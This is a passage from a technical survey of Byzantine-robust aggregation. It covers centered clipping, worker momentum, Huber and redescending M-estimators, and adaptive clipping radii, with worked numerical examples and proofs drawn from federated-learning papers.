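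The proof compares two situations that can look identical to the server. In the first, no worker is compromised. Each worker's gradient usually takes a standard value but has a small probability of being a large outlier, and these outliers help determine where the optimum lies. In the second, honest workers always send the standard value, and compromised workers imitate the outliers. With probability at least one half, the server receives the same collection of gradients in every round of both situations. The optimum differs between them, so any method that ignores which worker sent each gradient must miss it in at least one. However long the method trains, its final loss there exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ is the least curvature of the loss.

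Tracking which worker sent each message would reveal the attack, because the outliers come from different workers in different rounds in the first situation and always from the same few in the second. This also means that the attacker must be limited to a fixed set of workers, since no method would converge if the attacker could take over a new set each round.

The result does not transfer directly to a small team. The proof requires $f$, the number of compromised senders, to be at least $4(1 + \log t)$ after $t$ rounds, which is four for a single round and about 22 for a hundred.

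The remedy in the paper is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, each honest worker sends an average of roughly its last ten gradients. Honest noise is independent from round to round, so it mostly cancels in the average, while a steady push in one direction does not. The server doesn't need to store each worker's history, because the vectors it receives already include it. In the long run, the bound on the squared distance between two honest workers falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $0.2\sigma^2$. Compromised workers can still send any vector, but the distance within which they can pass as honest shrinks to about a third of what it was.

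Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training with momentum and a suitable robust aggregator converges. The average squared length of the true gradient falls at a rate of about $\sqrt{\sigma^2(1/n + \delta)/T}$ over $T$ rounds. Adding workers reduces the $1/n$ term, but $\delta$ stays the same if the share of compromised workers does, so a larger network cannot offset the slowdown that attackers cause.

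Momentum is harder to use on messages between acting agents. A worker's gradients vary mostly because it samples different data, so averaging them removes that variation and loses little useful information. But a teammate's messages vary because the situation changes, so if a car reports that it has just started to brake, averaging this with its last nine messages would obscure the braking. Averaging would distort a slowly changing signal, such as an estimate of a distant target's location, less.

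### The experiments of 2021

Karimireddy and colleagues tested these ideas on two image tasks that were standard at the time. In the first, 25 workers trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Five of the workers were malicious in every attack but one, which used 11. Both shares, 20% and 44%, are well above the 10% the theorem covers. They compared centered clipping, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

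Without momentum, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy to the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Adding momentum improved nearly all of them, and centered clipping did best in almost every test. Against the two attacks designed to build up over time, it was nearly as accurate as plain averaging with no attacker. It used a single clipping step per round, and its accuracy hardly changed across a wide range of clipping radii.

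The evidence is limited. Each experiment was run at least twice, which is not many repetitions, and none of the attacks was designed specifically against centered clipping. The default reference point was the previous round's aggregate, which an attacker can see and target.

The second task had no attackers. The data were MNIST digits, resampled so that each class had half as many examples as the one before. Sixteen workers each computed a gradient from one image at a time. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum stalled at about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits in the data, because their models had learned only those two digits. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean exceeded 75%.

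Gradients from images of the same digit resemble each other. In most rounds the two common digits supply most of the gradients, so a rule that selects a central gradient picks one of theirs. The same problem occurs in one dimension. If an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or -1 at random, the true mean is 0, but the median is +1 or -1 however many workers take part. Centered clipping with $v = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ leaves every value unchanged and returns the average.

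A rule that resists attackers well can still fail when there are none, because it treats unusual honest senders as outliers. This result concerns gradients, but it is perhaps the most relevant one in the paper for a team in which one agent may see something the others can't.

### When the majority agrees

Centered clipping lets a minority of messages influence the result, which is harmful when those messages are corrupted. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that train models without a server and exchange model parameters with their neighbors. They call an aggregator majority-dominant if it returns a vector $z$ whenever all the honest inputs equal $z$ and form a strict majority. The trimmed mean has this property, but they proved that one step of centered clipping does not if the receiver uses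 its own vector as the reference point and a radius above zero.

In their counterexample, an honest receiver and all its honest neighbors hold the same vector $z$, and the compromised neighbors all send some other vector $a$. With $v = z$, the honest residuals are zero, so only the compromised residuals affect the output. If $\tau$ is at least the distance from $z$ to $a$, nothing is clipped and the output is the plain average. If $\tau$ is smaller, the output lies $f\tau/n$ from $z$, in the direction of $a$. The output differs from $z$ in both cases.

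Suppose the receiver and three honest neighbors all hold (1, 0), and the compromised neighbor sends (-20, 0). With $\tau = 1$, centered clipping returns (0.8, 0). The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and returns exactly (1, 0). Repeating the clipping step makes the result slightly worse, as it converges to (0.75, 0).

This counterexample doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because the two use different radii. The theorem guarantees zero error if the honest vectors are identical and the reference point is already correct, but its radius shrinks with the disagreement among the honest senders and would be zero here. Peng and colleagues exclude a radius of zero because an agent that used it would never learn anything from its neighbors. With a fixed radius, centered clipping has no finite $\nu$ under the criterion of Gaucher and colleagues, just like norm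 clipping. The damage in the counterexample is still small and bounded, and the receiver can reduce it by choosing a smaller radius.

Majority-dominance is not always desirable. Peng and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound on the error in training by constructing two cases in which a majority-dominant rule receives the same inputs. In one, the unusual vectors come from agents with falsified labels, and in the other they come from honest agents whose data differ from the rest. The rule discards the unusual vectors in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

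In the earlier example of four zeros and a one, every $(1, \nu)$-robust aggregator must return 0. Centered clipping with $v = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$ returns 0.1, half the plain average. A receiver whose policy reacts to small values could still respond to an honest warning, but it would respond the same way to a false one.

Keeping messages from minority agents also does not guarantee good results when honest agents differ a lot. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues gave each of ten agents images of a single digit and reversed the labels of one agent. On a sparsely connected network, all five robust aggregators they compared, including centered clipping, did worse than a plain weighted average. The attack was mild because the poisoned agent followed the protocol and could not send arbitrary vectors.

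### What the receiver has to know beforehand

Given $v$ and $\tau$, centered clipping handles each message separately, so the receiver can clip a message as soon as it arrives and add it to a running total. Krum, by contrast, has to compare every message with every other. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, needed a rule that handles messages separately, for a server that applies each client's gradient on arrival instead of waiting for the slowest client. They call $v$ and $\tau$ side information, and they proved that no such rule can be robust without some side information.

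Their proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the receiver applies some fixed function $g$ to each message and averages the results. Let $n-1$ honest senders all send $a$, and let one compromised sender send $y$. The honest senders agree perfectly, so a robust rule must return $a$:

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,g(a) + \frac{1}{n}\,g(y) = a \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } y.$$

Setting $y = a$ gives $g(a) = a$ for every $a$, so $g$ is the identity and the rule is the plain average. But the plain average returns $a$ only if $y = a$, so no such function exists.

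Norm clipping with a fixed radius is a rule of this type, which is another way to see why it fails the stricter criterion. Centered clipping is also a fixed function once the receiver has fixed $v$ and $\tau$, so the same four-line argument applies to it. It can be robust only if $v$ and $\tau$ fit the messages that the honest senders are about to send. In the counterexample of Peng and colleagues, the reference point was perfect, but the radius was still too large for senders who agreed completely.

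With suitable side information, the guarantee can be much stronger than the one from 2021. Otsuka and colleagues analyzed a variant that drops residuals longer than a threshold $R$ instead of shortening them. They assume that the honest vectors are independent, that the receiver fixes the reference point $v$ and the threshold $R$ before seeing them, and that each honest vector's expected squared distance from $v$ is at most $V^2$. With $R^2 = V^2/\delta$, the expected squared error is at most $10\,\delta V^2$ for any compromised share $\delta$ below one half.

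The same argument also applies to a single step of centered clipping with $\tau^2 = V^2/\delta$. Shortening an honest residual discards less of it than dropping it would, and a compromised sender's contribution has the same maximum length in both cases. This removes the 10% limit, so the bound covers one attacker among five. With a spread like the running example's, $V^2$ is roughly 0.5 and the error bound is about 1.

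The difficulty now lies in finding a good reference point, because the bound grows with $V^2$. If a receiver's reference point is 10 away from its teammates' messages, $V^2$ is at least 100, and with one attacker among five, the permitted error rises to 14 or more.

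## Huber estimation and other M-estimators

A receiver can reduce its dependence on the reference point by repeating the clipping step on the same messages until its estimate stops moving. In the running example, repeated clipping from zero and from (1.4, 0.5) approached the same point, about (1.25, 0.494). That point minimizes a sum of penalties on its distances to the five messages, so it is an M-estimate. Other penalties give other aggregators, including the plain average and the geometric median. Some penalties can remove the remaining error of 0.25, but the result then depends on the starting point again.

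### Loss, pull and weight

Three functions of the distance $r$ between a message and the estimate describe an M-estimator. The first is the loss $\rho(r)$, the penalty for leaving a message at distance $r$. The receiver picks the vector $v$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(r_i), \qquad r_i = \|x_i - v\|.$$

The second is the derivative of the loss, $\psi(r) = \rho'(r)$, which measures how strongly a message pulls the estimate toward itself. At the minimum the pulls cancel. The third is the weight, $w(r) = \psi(r)/r$, the pull per unit of distance. With it, the condition that the pulls cancel becomes

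$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(r_i)\,(x_i - v) = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v = \frac{\sum_i w(r_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i w(r_i)}.$$

An M-estimate is therefore a weighted average of the messages, but the weights depend on $v$, so the receiver has to find the weights and $v$ together.

| Estimator | Loss | Pull | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $r^2/2$ | $r$ | 1 |
| Geometric median | $r$ | 1 | $1/r$ |
| Huber | $r^2/2$ up to $\tau$, then $\tau r - \tau^2/2$ | $r$ up to $\tau$, then $\tau$ | 1 up to $\tau$, then $\tau/r$ |
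| Tukey's biweight | $\frac{c^2}{6}\left(1-(1-r^2/c^2)^3\right)$ up to $c$, then $c^2/6$ | $r(1-r^2/c^2)^2$ up to $c$, then 0 | $(1-r^2/c^2)^2$ up to $c$, then 0 |

The Huber estimator behaves like the mean for nearby messages and like the geometric median for distant ones. A message's pull on the mean grows with its distance, so a single distant message can outweigh all the others, while every message pulls equally hard on the geometric median. The Huber estimator becomes the mean as $\tau$ goes to infinity and the geometric median as $\tau$ goes to zero (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023, *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*). In the running example, the error is 4.3 for the mean, 0.31 for the geometric median, and 0.25 for the Huber estimator with $\tau = 1$.

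In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Huber (1964, reprinted 1992) studied single numbers instead of vectors. He assumed that most measurements follow a normal distribution and the rest follow some other distribution. For large samples, he found estimators between the mean and the median that are the most robust, in a precise sense, among all estimators that shift with the data. The "M" in "M-estimator" stands for "maximum likelihood-type", because the squared loss of the mean is the maximum-likelihood choice when errors are normal. Huber's contamination is milder than that from a compromised teammate, who may look at the honest messages before choosing its own.

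The bounded derivative of the Huber loss protects the estimator by limiting how strongly any one message can pull it. Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, identifies a bounded derivative as the property that several otherwise different robust losses share.

### Centered clipping as gradient descent

For a vector residual $r$, the Huber loss is

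$$\rho_\tau(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\|r\|^2 & \text{if } \|r\| \le \tau,\\[2pt] \tau\|r\| - \tfrac12\tau^2 & \text{if } \|r\| > \tau.\end{cases}$$

To see how the loss of one message changes as the estimate moves, differentiate $\rho_\tau(x_i - v)$ with respect to $v$. If the message is within $\tau$, the gradient is $-(x_i - v)$. If it is farther away, the gradient has the same direction but length $\tau$. In both cases it is minus the clipped residual. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size $\eta$ is

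$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

With $\eta = 1/n$ this is exactly centered clipping, as Gaucher and colleagues note. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the two rules equivalent. This is true if clipping is repeated with a constant radius until it converges, but a single clipping step is only the first step toward the minimum.

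The connection explains some of the earlier results. The summed loss has a curvature of at most $n$, so a step of size $1/n$ can't raise it, but the step can still raise the error. Starting from (1.4, 0.5), repeated clipping lowers the summed loss from 21.93 to 21.88 while the error grows from 0.10 to 0.25. The receiver can calculate the loss but not the error, so it has no reason to stop early.

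The Huber loss is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. A bad starting point adds steps but does not change the answer.

In exchange, the receiver loses the guarantee that one step of centered clipping provides, which is that the estimate stays within $\tau$ of the reference point even if every sender is compromised. Repeated steps can move the estimate any distance, by up to $\tau$ each time. The receiver now depends on an honest majority. When the estimate is far from the honest messages, each of them pulls it back with strength $\tau$, while the $f$ compromised senders can pull the other way with a total strength of at most $f\tau$. The breakdown point is therefore about one half, as for the geometric median.

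### The bias that remains

Even at the minimum, the compromised senders keep some influence. As the previous section showed, if no honest message is farther than $\tau$ from the estimate and all $f$ compromised senders push the same way at full length, the distance to the honest mean $h$ is

$$\|v - h\| = \frac{f\tau}{n-f}.$$

With one compromised sender among five and $\tau = 1$, the formula $f\tau/(n-f)$ gives an error of 0.25. Four among twenty give the same error, so a larger team is safer only if the compromised share is smaller. The formula also follows from the error of a single clipping step. Each step multiplies the existing error by $f/n$ and adds at most $f\tau/n$, so the contributions from all steps sum to at most $f\tau/(n-f)$.

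Outliers still affect the Huber estimate. A distant message gets a low weight, but its pull, which is the weight times the distance, stays at $\tau$. In the example, the corrupted message (-20, 0) has a weight of about 0.047 at the minimum. If the attacker sends (-2000, 0) instead, the weight drops to 0.0005, but the estimate is still 0.25 west of the honest mean. The attacker could do the same damage by sending (0.25, 0.5), which is only 1.25 from the honest mean and gets full weight.

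### Reweighted averaging

The weighted-average formula suggests another way to find the minimum. The receiver computes the weights from its current estimate, averages the messages with those weights, and repeats:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

Here is one iteration from $v = (0, 0)$ with $\tau = 1$:

| Message | Distance | Weight | Weight × message |
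|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1.00, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.50 | (1.00, 0) |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.45 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| (-20, 0) | 20.00 | 0.05 | (-1.00, 0) |

The weights sum to 2.70 and the weighted messages sum to (2.60, 1.15), so the new estimate is (0.96, 0.43), with an error of 0.54. A clipping step from zero adds up the same five vectors but divides by 5, which gives (0.52, 0.23) and an error of 1.02. In general, the two methods move in the same direction, but reweighting takes a longer step whenever some weights are below 1. Two more reweighting iterations reduce the error to 0.31 and then 0.25, whereas clipping still has an error of 0.26 after five steps. From the better starting point (1.4, 0.5), a single reweighted average gives (1.252, 0.494), almost exactly the minimum.

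Zhao and colleagues derived this iteration from Weiszfeld's algorithm for computing the geometric median. Weiszfeld's weights are $1/r$, and capping them at 1 avoids division by zero when the estimate lands on a message. Zhao and colleagues report that the iteration converges quickly in almost all practical cases, though there is no general theoretical guarantee of this. The computation per iteration is proportional to the number of senders times the message length.

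Reweighted averaging resembles attention in that both produce a weighted average of messages. But in TarMAC, a sender also supplies the signature that helps determine its own weight, and in the earlier attention example a compromised sender used this to get a weight of 0.83. In the table above, the corrupted message gets 0.05 of a total weight of 2.70, or less than 2%. The sender could increase that share only by sending a message closer to the estimate, which would then pull the estimate over a shorter distance. A designer can also run a few of these iterations as a neural network layer, as some graph neural networks do.

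### Huber aggregation of gradients

Zhao and colleagues proposed the Huber estimator as an aggregator for servers that collect gradients. Their main theorem covers $n$ clients with $s$ training examples each. It assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the gradient of an example is very rarely far from the average. The gradients have $d$ entries, and $\delta = f/n$ is again the compromised share. The radius should be about $\sqrt{d/s}$ times a logarithmic factor, which is roughly the distance of a typical honest gradient from the true one. With high probability, the error of the aggregate is then at most of order

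$$\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-2\delta}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}\right)\sqrt{d},$$

again up to a logarithmic factor.

The first term is the error caused by the attack, and the second is the sampling error that would remain without any attacker. For a small $\delta$, the first term is close to the bias $f\tau/(n-f)$ with $\tau$ set to about $\sqrt{d/s}$. The factor $1/\sqrt{1-2\delta}$ increases this term slowly as the attackers approach a majority, from 1.3 times when 20% of the clients are compromised to 2.2 times at 40%. For the trimmed mean, the corresponding factor is $1/(1-2\delta)$, which is 5 at 40%.

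The attack term grows in proportion to $\delta$. In the 2021 guarantee for centered clipping, the squared error was of order $\delta\rho^2$, so the error grew with $\sqrt{\delta}$. If 1% of the senders are compromised, the 2021 bound is a tenth of the honest spread instead of a hundredth, ignoring constants. It is larger because the 2021 theorem limits only the variance of the honest vectors. A few of them may therefore be very far out, and the radius has to be about $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$ to avoid distorting them too much. If such honest outliers are very rare, a radius close to the typical distance is enough. This radius doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the server doesn't need to know how many senders are compromised.

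The theorem has two weaknesses that matter for messages. The error grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so long vectors are harder to protect. When clients have different data, the bound also gains a term that grows with $\delta$, $d$, and how much the clients' true gradients differ. More data per client does not reduce that term. Teammates who see different parts of the environment face a similar problem, because averaging would not remove the differences between their messages. Gaucher and colleagues avoid assumptions about the honest vectors by recomputing the radius from the sorted distances, which gives a guarantee of $\nu = 2f/(n-3f)$.

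Zhao and colleagues also consider clients with unequal amounts of data. A client with few examples sends a noisier gradient, which is likely to be farther from the rest, so they give such clients a larger radius and a smaller weight in the loss. A receiver could do the same for teammates with poor sensors, but these teammates must be identified in advance, because a compromised teammate could falsely claim to have a poor sensor.

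In the experiments, 500 clients either fitted a linear model with 50 parameters or trained a small network on MNIST digits. A fifth of the clients were compromised, or 40% in one set of MNIST tests. Zhao and colleagues gave the older aggregators an advantage by tuning them with the exact number of attackers, but the Huber aggregator still did best overall. It also worked well against an attack designed for it, in which each compromised client shifts its honest gradient by a distance of $\tau$ against the signs of the average gradient. With 40% of clients compromised, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean did much worse under some attacks, while the Huber aggregator still worked well. These results are encouraging for gradients, but the models were simple and there were far more senders than in any team discussed so far.

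### Letting the pull fall to zero

If a constant pull causes the bias, the obvious fix is to make the pull of a distant message fall to zero. Estimators that do this are called redescending. The classic example is Tukey's biweight, which *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2019) traces to a 1974 paper by Beaton and Tukey. Its pull rises to a maximum of about $0.29c$ at a distance of $c/\sqrt5$, then falls smoothly to zero at $c$.

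Wang and colleagues proposed a simpler loss for federated learning, the truncated quadratic. For a message at distance $r$ from the estimate, the loss is $r^2/2$ up to $r = \tau$ and stays at $\tau^2/2$ beyond. Messages within $\tau$ of the estimate therefore get weight 1 and all others get weight 0, so the estimate is the plain average of the messages within $\tau$ of it.

With $\tau = 1$ and a start at (1.4, 0.5), this rule recovers the honest mean exactly in the running example. All four honest messages are within 0.78 of the start, and the corrupted one gets a weight of zero. The biweight with $c = 3$ also ends at the honest mean, partly because the four honest messages in this example happen to be equally far from it and so get equal weights. If the messages were less symmetrical, the outer ones would get somewhat less weight.

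This fails if the receiver starts from a bad estimate. If it starts at the corrupted message, (-20, 0), every honest message is at least 21 away and has no influence, so the estimate stays there. This point is a local minimum of the truncated quadratic, with a summed loss of 2, compared with 1.5 at the honest mean.

Starting at the plain average does not solve the problem. In the example, that average is (-2.8, 0.4) and no message lies within a distance of 1, so the estimate never moves. An attacker who can predict the honest messages can also choose where the average falls. Sending (-13.5, -4.5) puts it at (-1.5, -0.5), the negative of the honest mean. The nearest message is then about 2.5 away, so the receiver's estimate stays exactly at the attacker's target.

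As Loh notes, redescending losses are never convex, so they all have this problem. For linear regression, Loh first minimizes a convex loss such as Huber's, then uses the result as the starting point for minimizing the redescending loss. If that starting point is close enough to the truth, the second search provably stays nearby and converges. In the running example, the Huber step gives (1.25, 0.494). Every honest message is within 0.91 of that point, so minimizing the truncated quadratic from there moves the estimate to (1.5, 0.5) and removes all the bias. Loh added the second step to gain precision when errors have heavy tails, but it also works against a distant attacker.

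Zhang and colleagues studied when the starting point no longer affects the estimate, again in linear regression. They showed that every point where the search could stop lies in a ball around the true parameters, and that the loss curves upward throughout a second ball with the same center. If the first ball fits inside the second, there is only one stopping point, and gradient descent finds it from anywhere. As the share of outliers grows, the first ball expands and the second shrinks, so outliers make the estimate harder to compute as well as less accurate. The result requires many samples relative to the number of parameters, so it would not apply to five messages.

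A redescending rule also discards an honest teammate's message when it is far from the others. In the earlier case of four zeros and a one, with $\tau = 0.5$, the Huber estimate is 0.125, so the lone message has some influence. The truncated quadratic, starting from zero, returns 0, which is correct if the 1 is a lie but misses the danger if the 1 is the only warning of a fire.

### The truncated quadratic in practice

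Wang and colleagues set the radius from an estimate of how far the honest vectors should be:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(D^2 + S\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance from the current estimate to the honest mean and $S$ is the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. The server knows neither, so it uses the coordinate-wise median in place of the honest mean. For $S$, it takes the median absolute deviation of each coordinate (the median distance from the median) and sums the squares.

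This rule makes the search much less sensitive to its starting point. In the running example, the coordinate-wise median is (1, 0) and the estimate of $S$ is 1. From the plain average, (-2.8, 0.4), the formula gives a radius of 7.9, which includes all four honest messages but not the corrupted one, 17.2 away. The estimate then moves to (0.64, 0.48), the radius shrinks to 2.3, and later steps converge to the honest mean. Much of this robustness comes from the median, which is already robust and gives the receiver a rough location for the honest messages. The receiver must also choose $\delta$, though Wang and colleagues found that assuming nearly half the clients are compromised works well enough.

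They present the bias of the Huber estimator as the flaw that their rule fixes. With their radius, and with all attackers pushing the same way, the formula $f\tau/(n-f)$ gives a squared bias of $\frac{f}{n-2f}S$. In the running example that is an error of 0.41. It is also exactly the lower bound from the first section, below which no aggregator can guarantee its error for every set of messages. The truncated quadratic does better against distant messages, but on some other set it must do at least this badly. In fact, Wang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for both rules, with

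$$\nu = \frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}},$$

which is 4 when a fifth of the senders are compromised.

The truncated quadratic helps only if the attacker's messages are farther away than they need to be, because an attacker who knows the radius $\tau$ can stay inside it. With $\tau = 1$ and a start at the Huber estimate, the message (0.25, 0.5) gets full weight, and the truncated quadratic returns (1.25, 0.5), which has the same error of 0.25 as the Huber estimate.

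The experiments fit this picture fairly well. In one test on MNIST, 7 of 20 clients were compromised and half the training data were sorted by label, so clients held different digits. Against an attack that sent oversized multiples of the average honest gradient, the truncated quadratic reached 96.5% accuracy and the Huber aggregator 81.5%. The Huber aggregator did better against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, which stays within the normal variation (94.3% to 91.5%), and when every compromised client copied the gradient of one honest client (96.0% to 94.1%). On CIFAR-10, with 4 of 25 clients compromised, the truncated quadratic again did better against the oversized attack, 68.2% to 42.2%.

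When the attackers reversed their gradients on MNIST, the Huber aggregator's accuracy fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing, while the truncated quadratic reached 95.4%. This result is harder to interpret, because a bounded pull should prevent a complete collapse if the radius is small compared with the average gradient. But when clients hold different data, the distances between their gradients can be much larger than the length of the average gradient. With 7 of 20 clients compromised, the bias formula above allows a squared error of about $1.2S$, which could be enough to reverse the average. If the Huber aggregator used the same radius, this error may explain the collapse, and a smaller radius might have helped.

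### How far one message can move each rule

Statisticians compare estimators by plotting how much one extra data point changes the result. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, apply this idea to aggregators. If $Y$ contains the honest vectors and $z$ is the added one, the sensitivity curve is

$$\mathrm{SC}(z) = n\left(F(Y \cup \{z\}) - F(Y)\right),$$

where $F$ is the aggregator and $n$ counts all the vectors, including $z$. The highest point of the curve shows the worst that one vector can do. The distance at which the curve returns to zero for good, if it does, is the rejection point.

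In the running example, all the rules below return the honest mean when given only the four honest messages. The table shows how far a fifth message from an attacker pushing west can shift the estimate. The two redescending rules start from the Huber estimate with $\tau = 1$, as in Loh's remedy. Multiplying the shifts by five gives the sensitivity curve.

| Aggregator | Shift from (-20, 0) | Largest shift | Distance from the honest mean that causes it |
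|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.3 | unlimited | the farther the better |
| Geometric median | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 or more |
| Huber, $\tau = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 or more |
| Tukey's biweight, $c = 3$ | 0 | 0.28 | 1.62 |
| Truncated quadratic, $\tau = 1$ | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The second column shows that a well-placed message moves all the robust rules by about the same amount, although the redescending rules look far better than the others in the first column. With the geometric median, the attacker can hide its message among the honest ones, because a message there moves the estimate as much as one a thousand steps away.

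The largest shift also depends on tuning. A rule that rejects messages needs a large radius, or it will discard too many honest ones. Schroth and colleagues use common settings from the literature, $c = 4.685$ for the biweight and a cutoff of 2.7955 for the truncated quadratic, which they call the Talwar estimator, both in units of the typical spread. The strongest pull is 1.34 for the biweight and 2.80 for the truncated quadratic, so an attacker just inside the truncated quadratic's cutoff can pull about twice as hard as the biweight ever allows.

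Schroth and colleagues used the curve to design an attack. The attacker finds the distance at which the curve peaks, places its vector there, and pushes in the same direction every round. They tested the attack on 30 agents that train models without a server by exchanging parameters with their neighbors. Against a Huber estimator applied to each coordinate separately, it reduced accuracy on MNIST to the level of random guessing and did more harm than sending huge values or using the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Much of the damage came from small shifts that added up over many rounds of training, which can't happen to a receiver with no memory.

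In tests without attackers, Schroth and colleagues found that the Huber estimator matched the plain average at about 98% accuracy on MNIST, while the truncated quadratic reached about 96%. In a linear regression with 10 parameters, also without attackers, the biweight and the truncated quadratic took much longer to converge than the other rules when they treated each vector as a whole. The researchers suspect that each agent had too few vectors for the number of entries, since these versions also estimate how the entries vary together. This is relevant to small teams, because a receiver with five teammates and messages of 100 entries would have far fewer vectors per entry.

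## Setting the clipping radius

The running example has used radii of 1, 2 and 2.5, all chosen by looking at the honest messages. A real receiver can't do this, but it still has to choose a radius that limits an attacker's influence without clipping off too much honest information. Schroth and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off in statistics, where limiting the worst effect of an outlier also makes an estimator less efficient on clean data. The plain average is the most efficient estimator but puts no limit on that effect.

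### What each radius costs

The trade-off is easiest to see if the receiver divides the sum of the clipped residuals by $n-f$, the number of honest messages, instead of by $n$. This lengthens each step but doesn't change the point at which repeated steps with a given radius stop, because the clipped residuals still cancel there. It also means that a step would land exactly on the honest mean $h$ if clipping left the honest messages alone and the attackers added nothing. All the error therefore comes from the length that clipping removes from honest residuals and from the attackers' push. If $r_i$ is the length of honest residual $i$,

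$$\|v_{\text{new}} - h\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n-f}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \max(r_i - \tau,\, 0) \;+\; f\tau\right].$$

In the running example with $v = (1.4, 0.5)$, the honest residuals have lengths 0.64, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.78, and there is one attacker.

| Radius | Honest length clipped off | Attacker's largest push | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 1.24 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
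| 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

Raising the radius by a small amount lets each of the $f$ attackers push that much harder, but it also restores the same amount of each honest residual that the rule is clipping. This lowers the bound as long as the rule clips more than $f$ honest messages, so the bound is smallest when the rule clips about $f$ of them.

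The bound is loose at small radii because it adds up the lengths of the parts removed by clipping, even when those parts point in different directions and would mostly cancel. With a radius of zero, the estimate stays at $v$, which is only 0.1 from the honest mean, while the bound is 0.71. The receiver can't count on an error this small, because $v$ just happens to be close to the honest mean here.

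The receiver also doesn't know which messages are honest, so it can only count the total number clipped. If all $f$ attackers send distant messages, the rule will clip those along with about $f$ honest ones, which makes about $2f$ in total. This suggests using the $2f$-th largest residual as the radius.

### A radius from the ranking

Gaucher and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. At each step, the receiver measures the distance from its current estimate to every message and sets $\tau$ to the $2f$-th largest distance. It then clips the residuals to $\tau$, divides their sum by $n-f$, and adds the result to the estimate. The receiver needs to know only $f$ or an upper bound on it.

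With $f = 1$ and $v = (1.4, 0.5)$, the radius is the second-largest residual length, 0.78. Clipping shortens the corrupted residual to about (-0.78, -0.02), and the five residuals then sum to (-0.38, -0.02). Adding a quarter of this sum to $v$ gives a new estimate of (1.305, 0.495), with an error of 0.195. With further steps, the error settles at 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a fixed radius of 1.

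The adaptive radius helps more when the starting point is bad. When the estimate starts at zero, the radius shrinks from 2.24 to 1.17, 0.94 and 0.89 as the estimate approaches the honest messages, and the error falls to 0.56, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.22. With a fixed radius of 1, the error is still 0.29 after four steps. If the honest messages were 100 away, the fixed radius would need about 170 steps to reach them against an attacker pushing the other way. The adaptive radius would start near 100, and each step would leave at most about a quarter of the remaining distance.

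The rule also handles the counterexample of Peng and colleagues, in which the receiver and all its honest neighbors hold the same vector. If $v$ equals that vector and the honest messages sufficiently outnumber the attackers', the $2f$-th largest residual is zero, so the radius is zero and the output is exactly right.

### Why it works

The proof takes a few lines. Pick any set $S$ of $n-f$ messages and treat them as the honest ones. Let $T$ contain the members of $S$ that are among the $2f$ messages farthest from $v$. At most $f$ of those $2f$ messages lie outside $S$, so $T$ has at least $f$ members and at most $2f$. Clipping removes $r_i - \tau$ from each message in $T$ and nothing from the rest of $S$, so the bracket in the error bound is

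$$\sum_{i\in T}(r_i - \tau) + f\tau \;=\; \sum_{i \in T} r_i - (|T| - f)\,\tau \;\le\; \sum_{i\in T} r_i.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of at most $2f$ numbers is at most $2f$ times the sum of their squares. Write $\bar{x}_S$ for the mean of $S$ and $s^2$ for the mean squared distance of its members from $\bar{x}_S$. The mean squared residual in $S$ equals $\|v - \bar{x}_S\|^2 + s^2$, and so

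$$\|v_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2f}{(n-f)^2}\sum_{i\in S} r_i^2 \;=\; a\left(\|v - \bar{x}_S\|^2 + s^2\right), \qquad a = \frac{2f}{n-f}.$$

Each step thus multiplies the old squared error by at most $a$ and adds at most $a s^2$. If $a$ is below 1, the bound approaches $\frac{a}{1-a}s^2$ as the steps repeat, which gives

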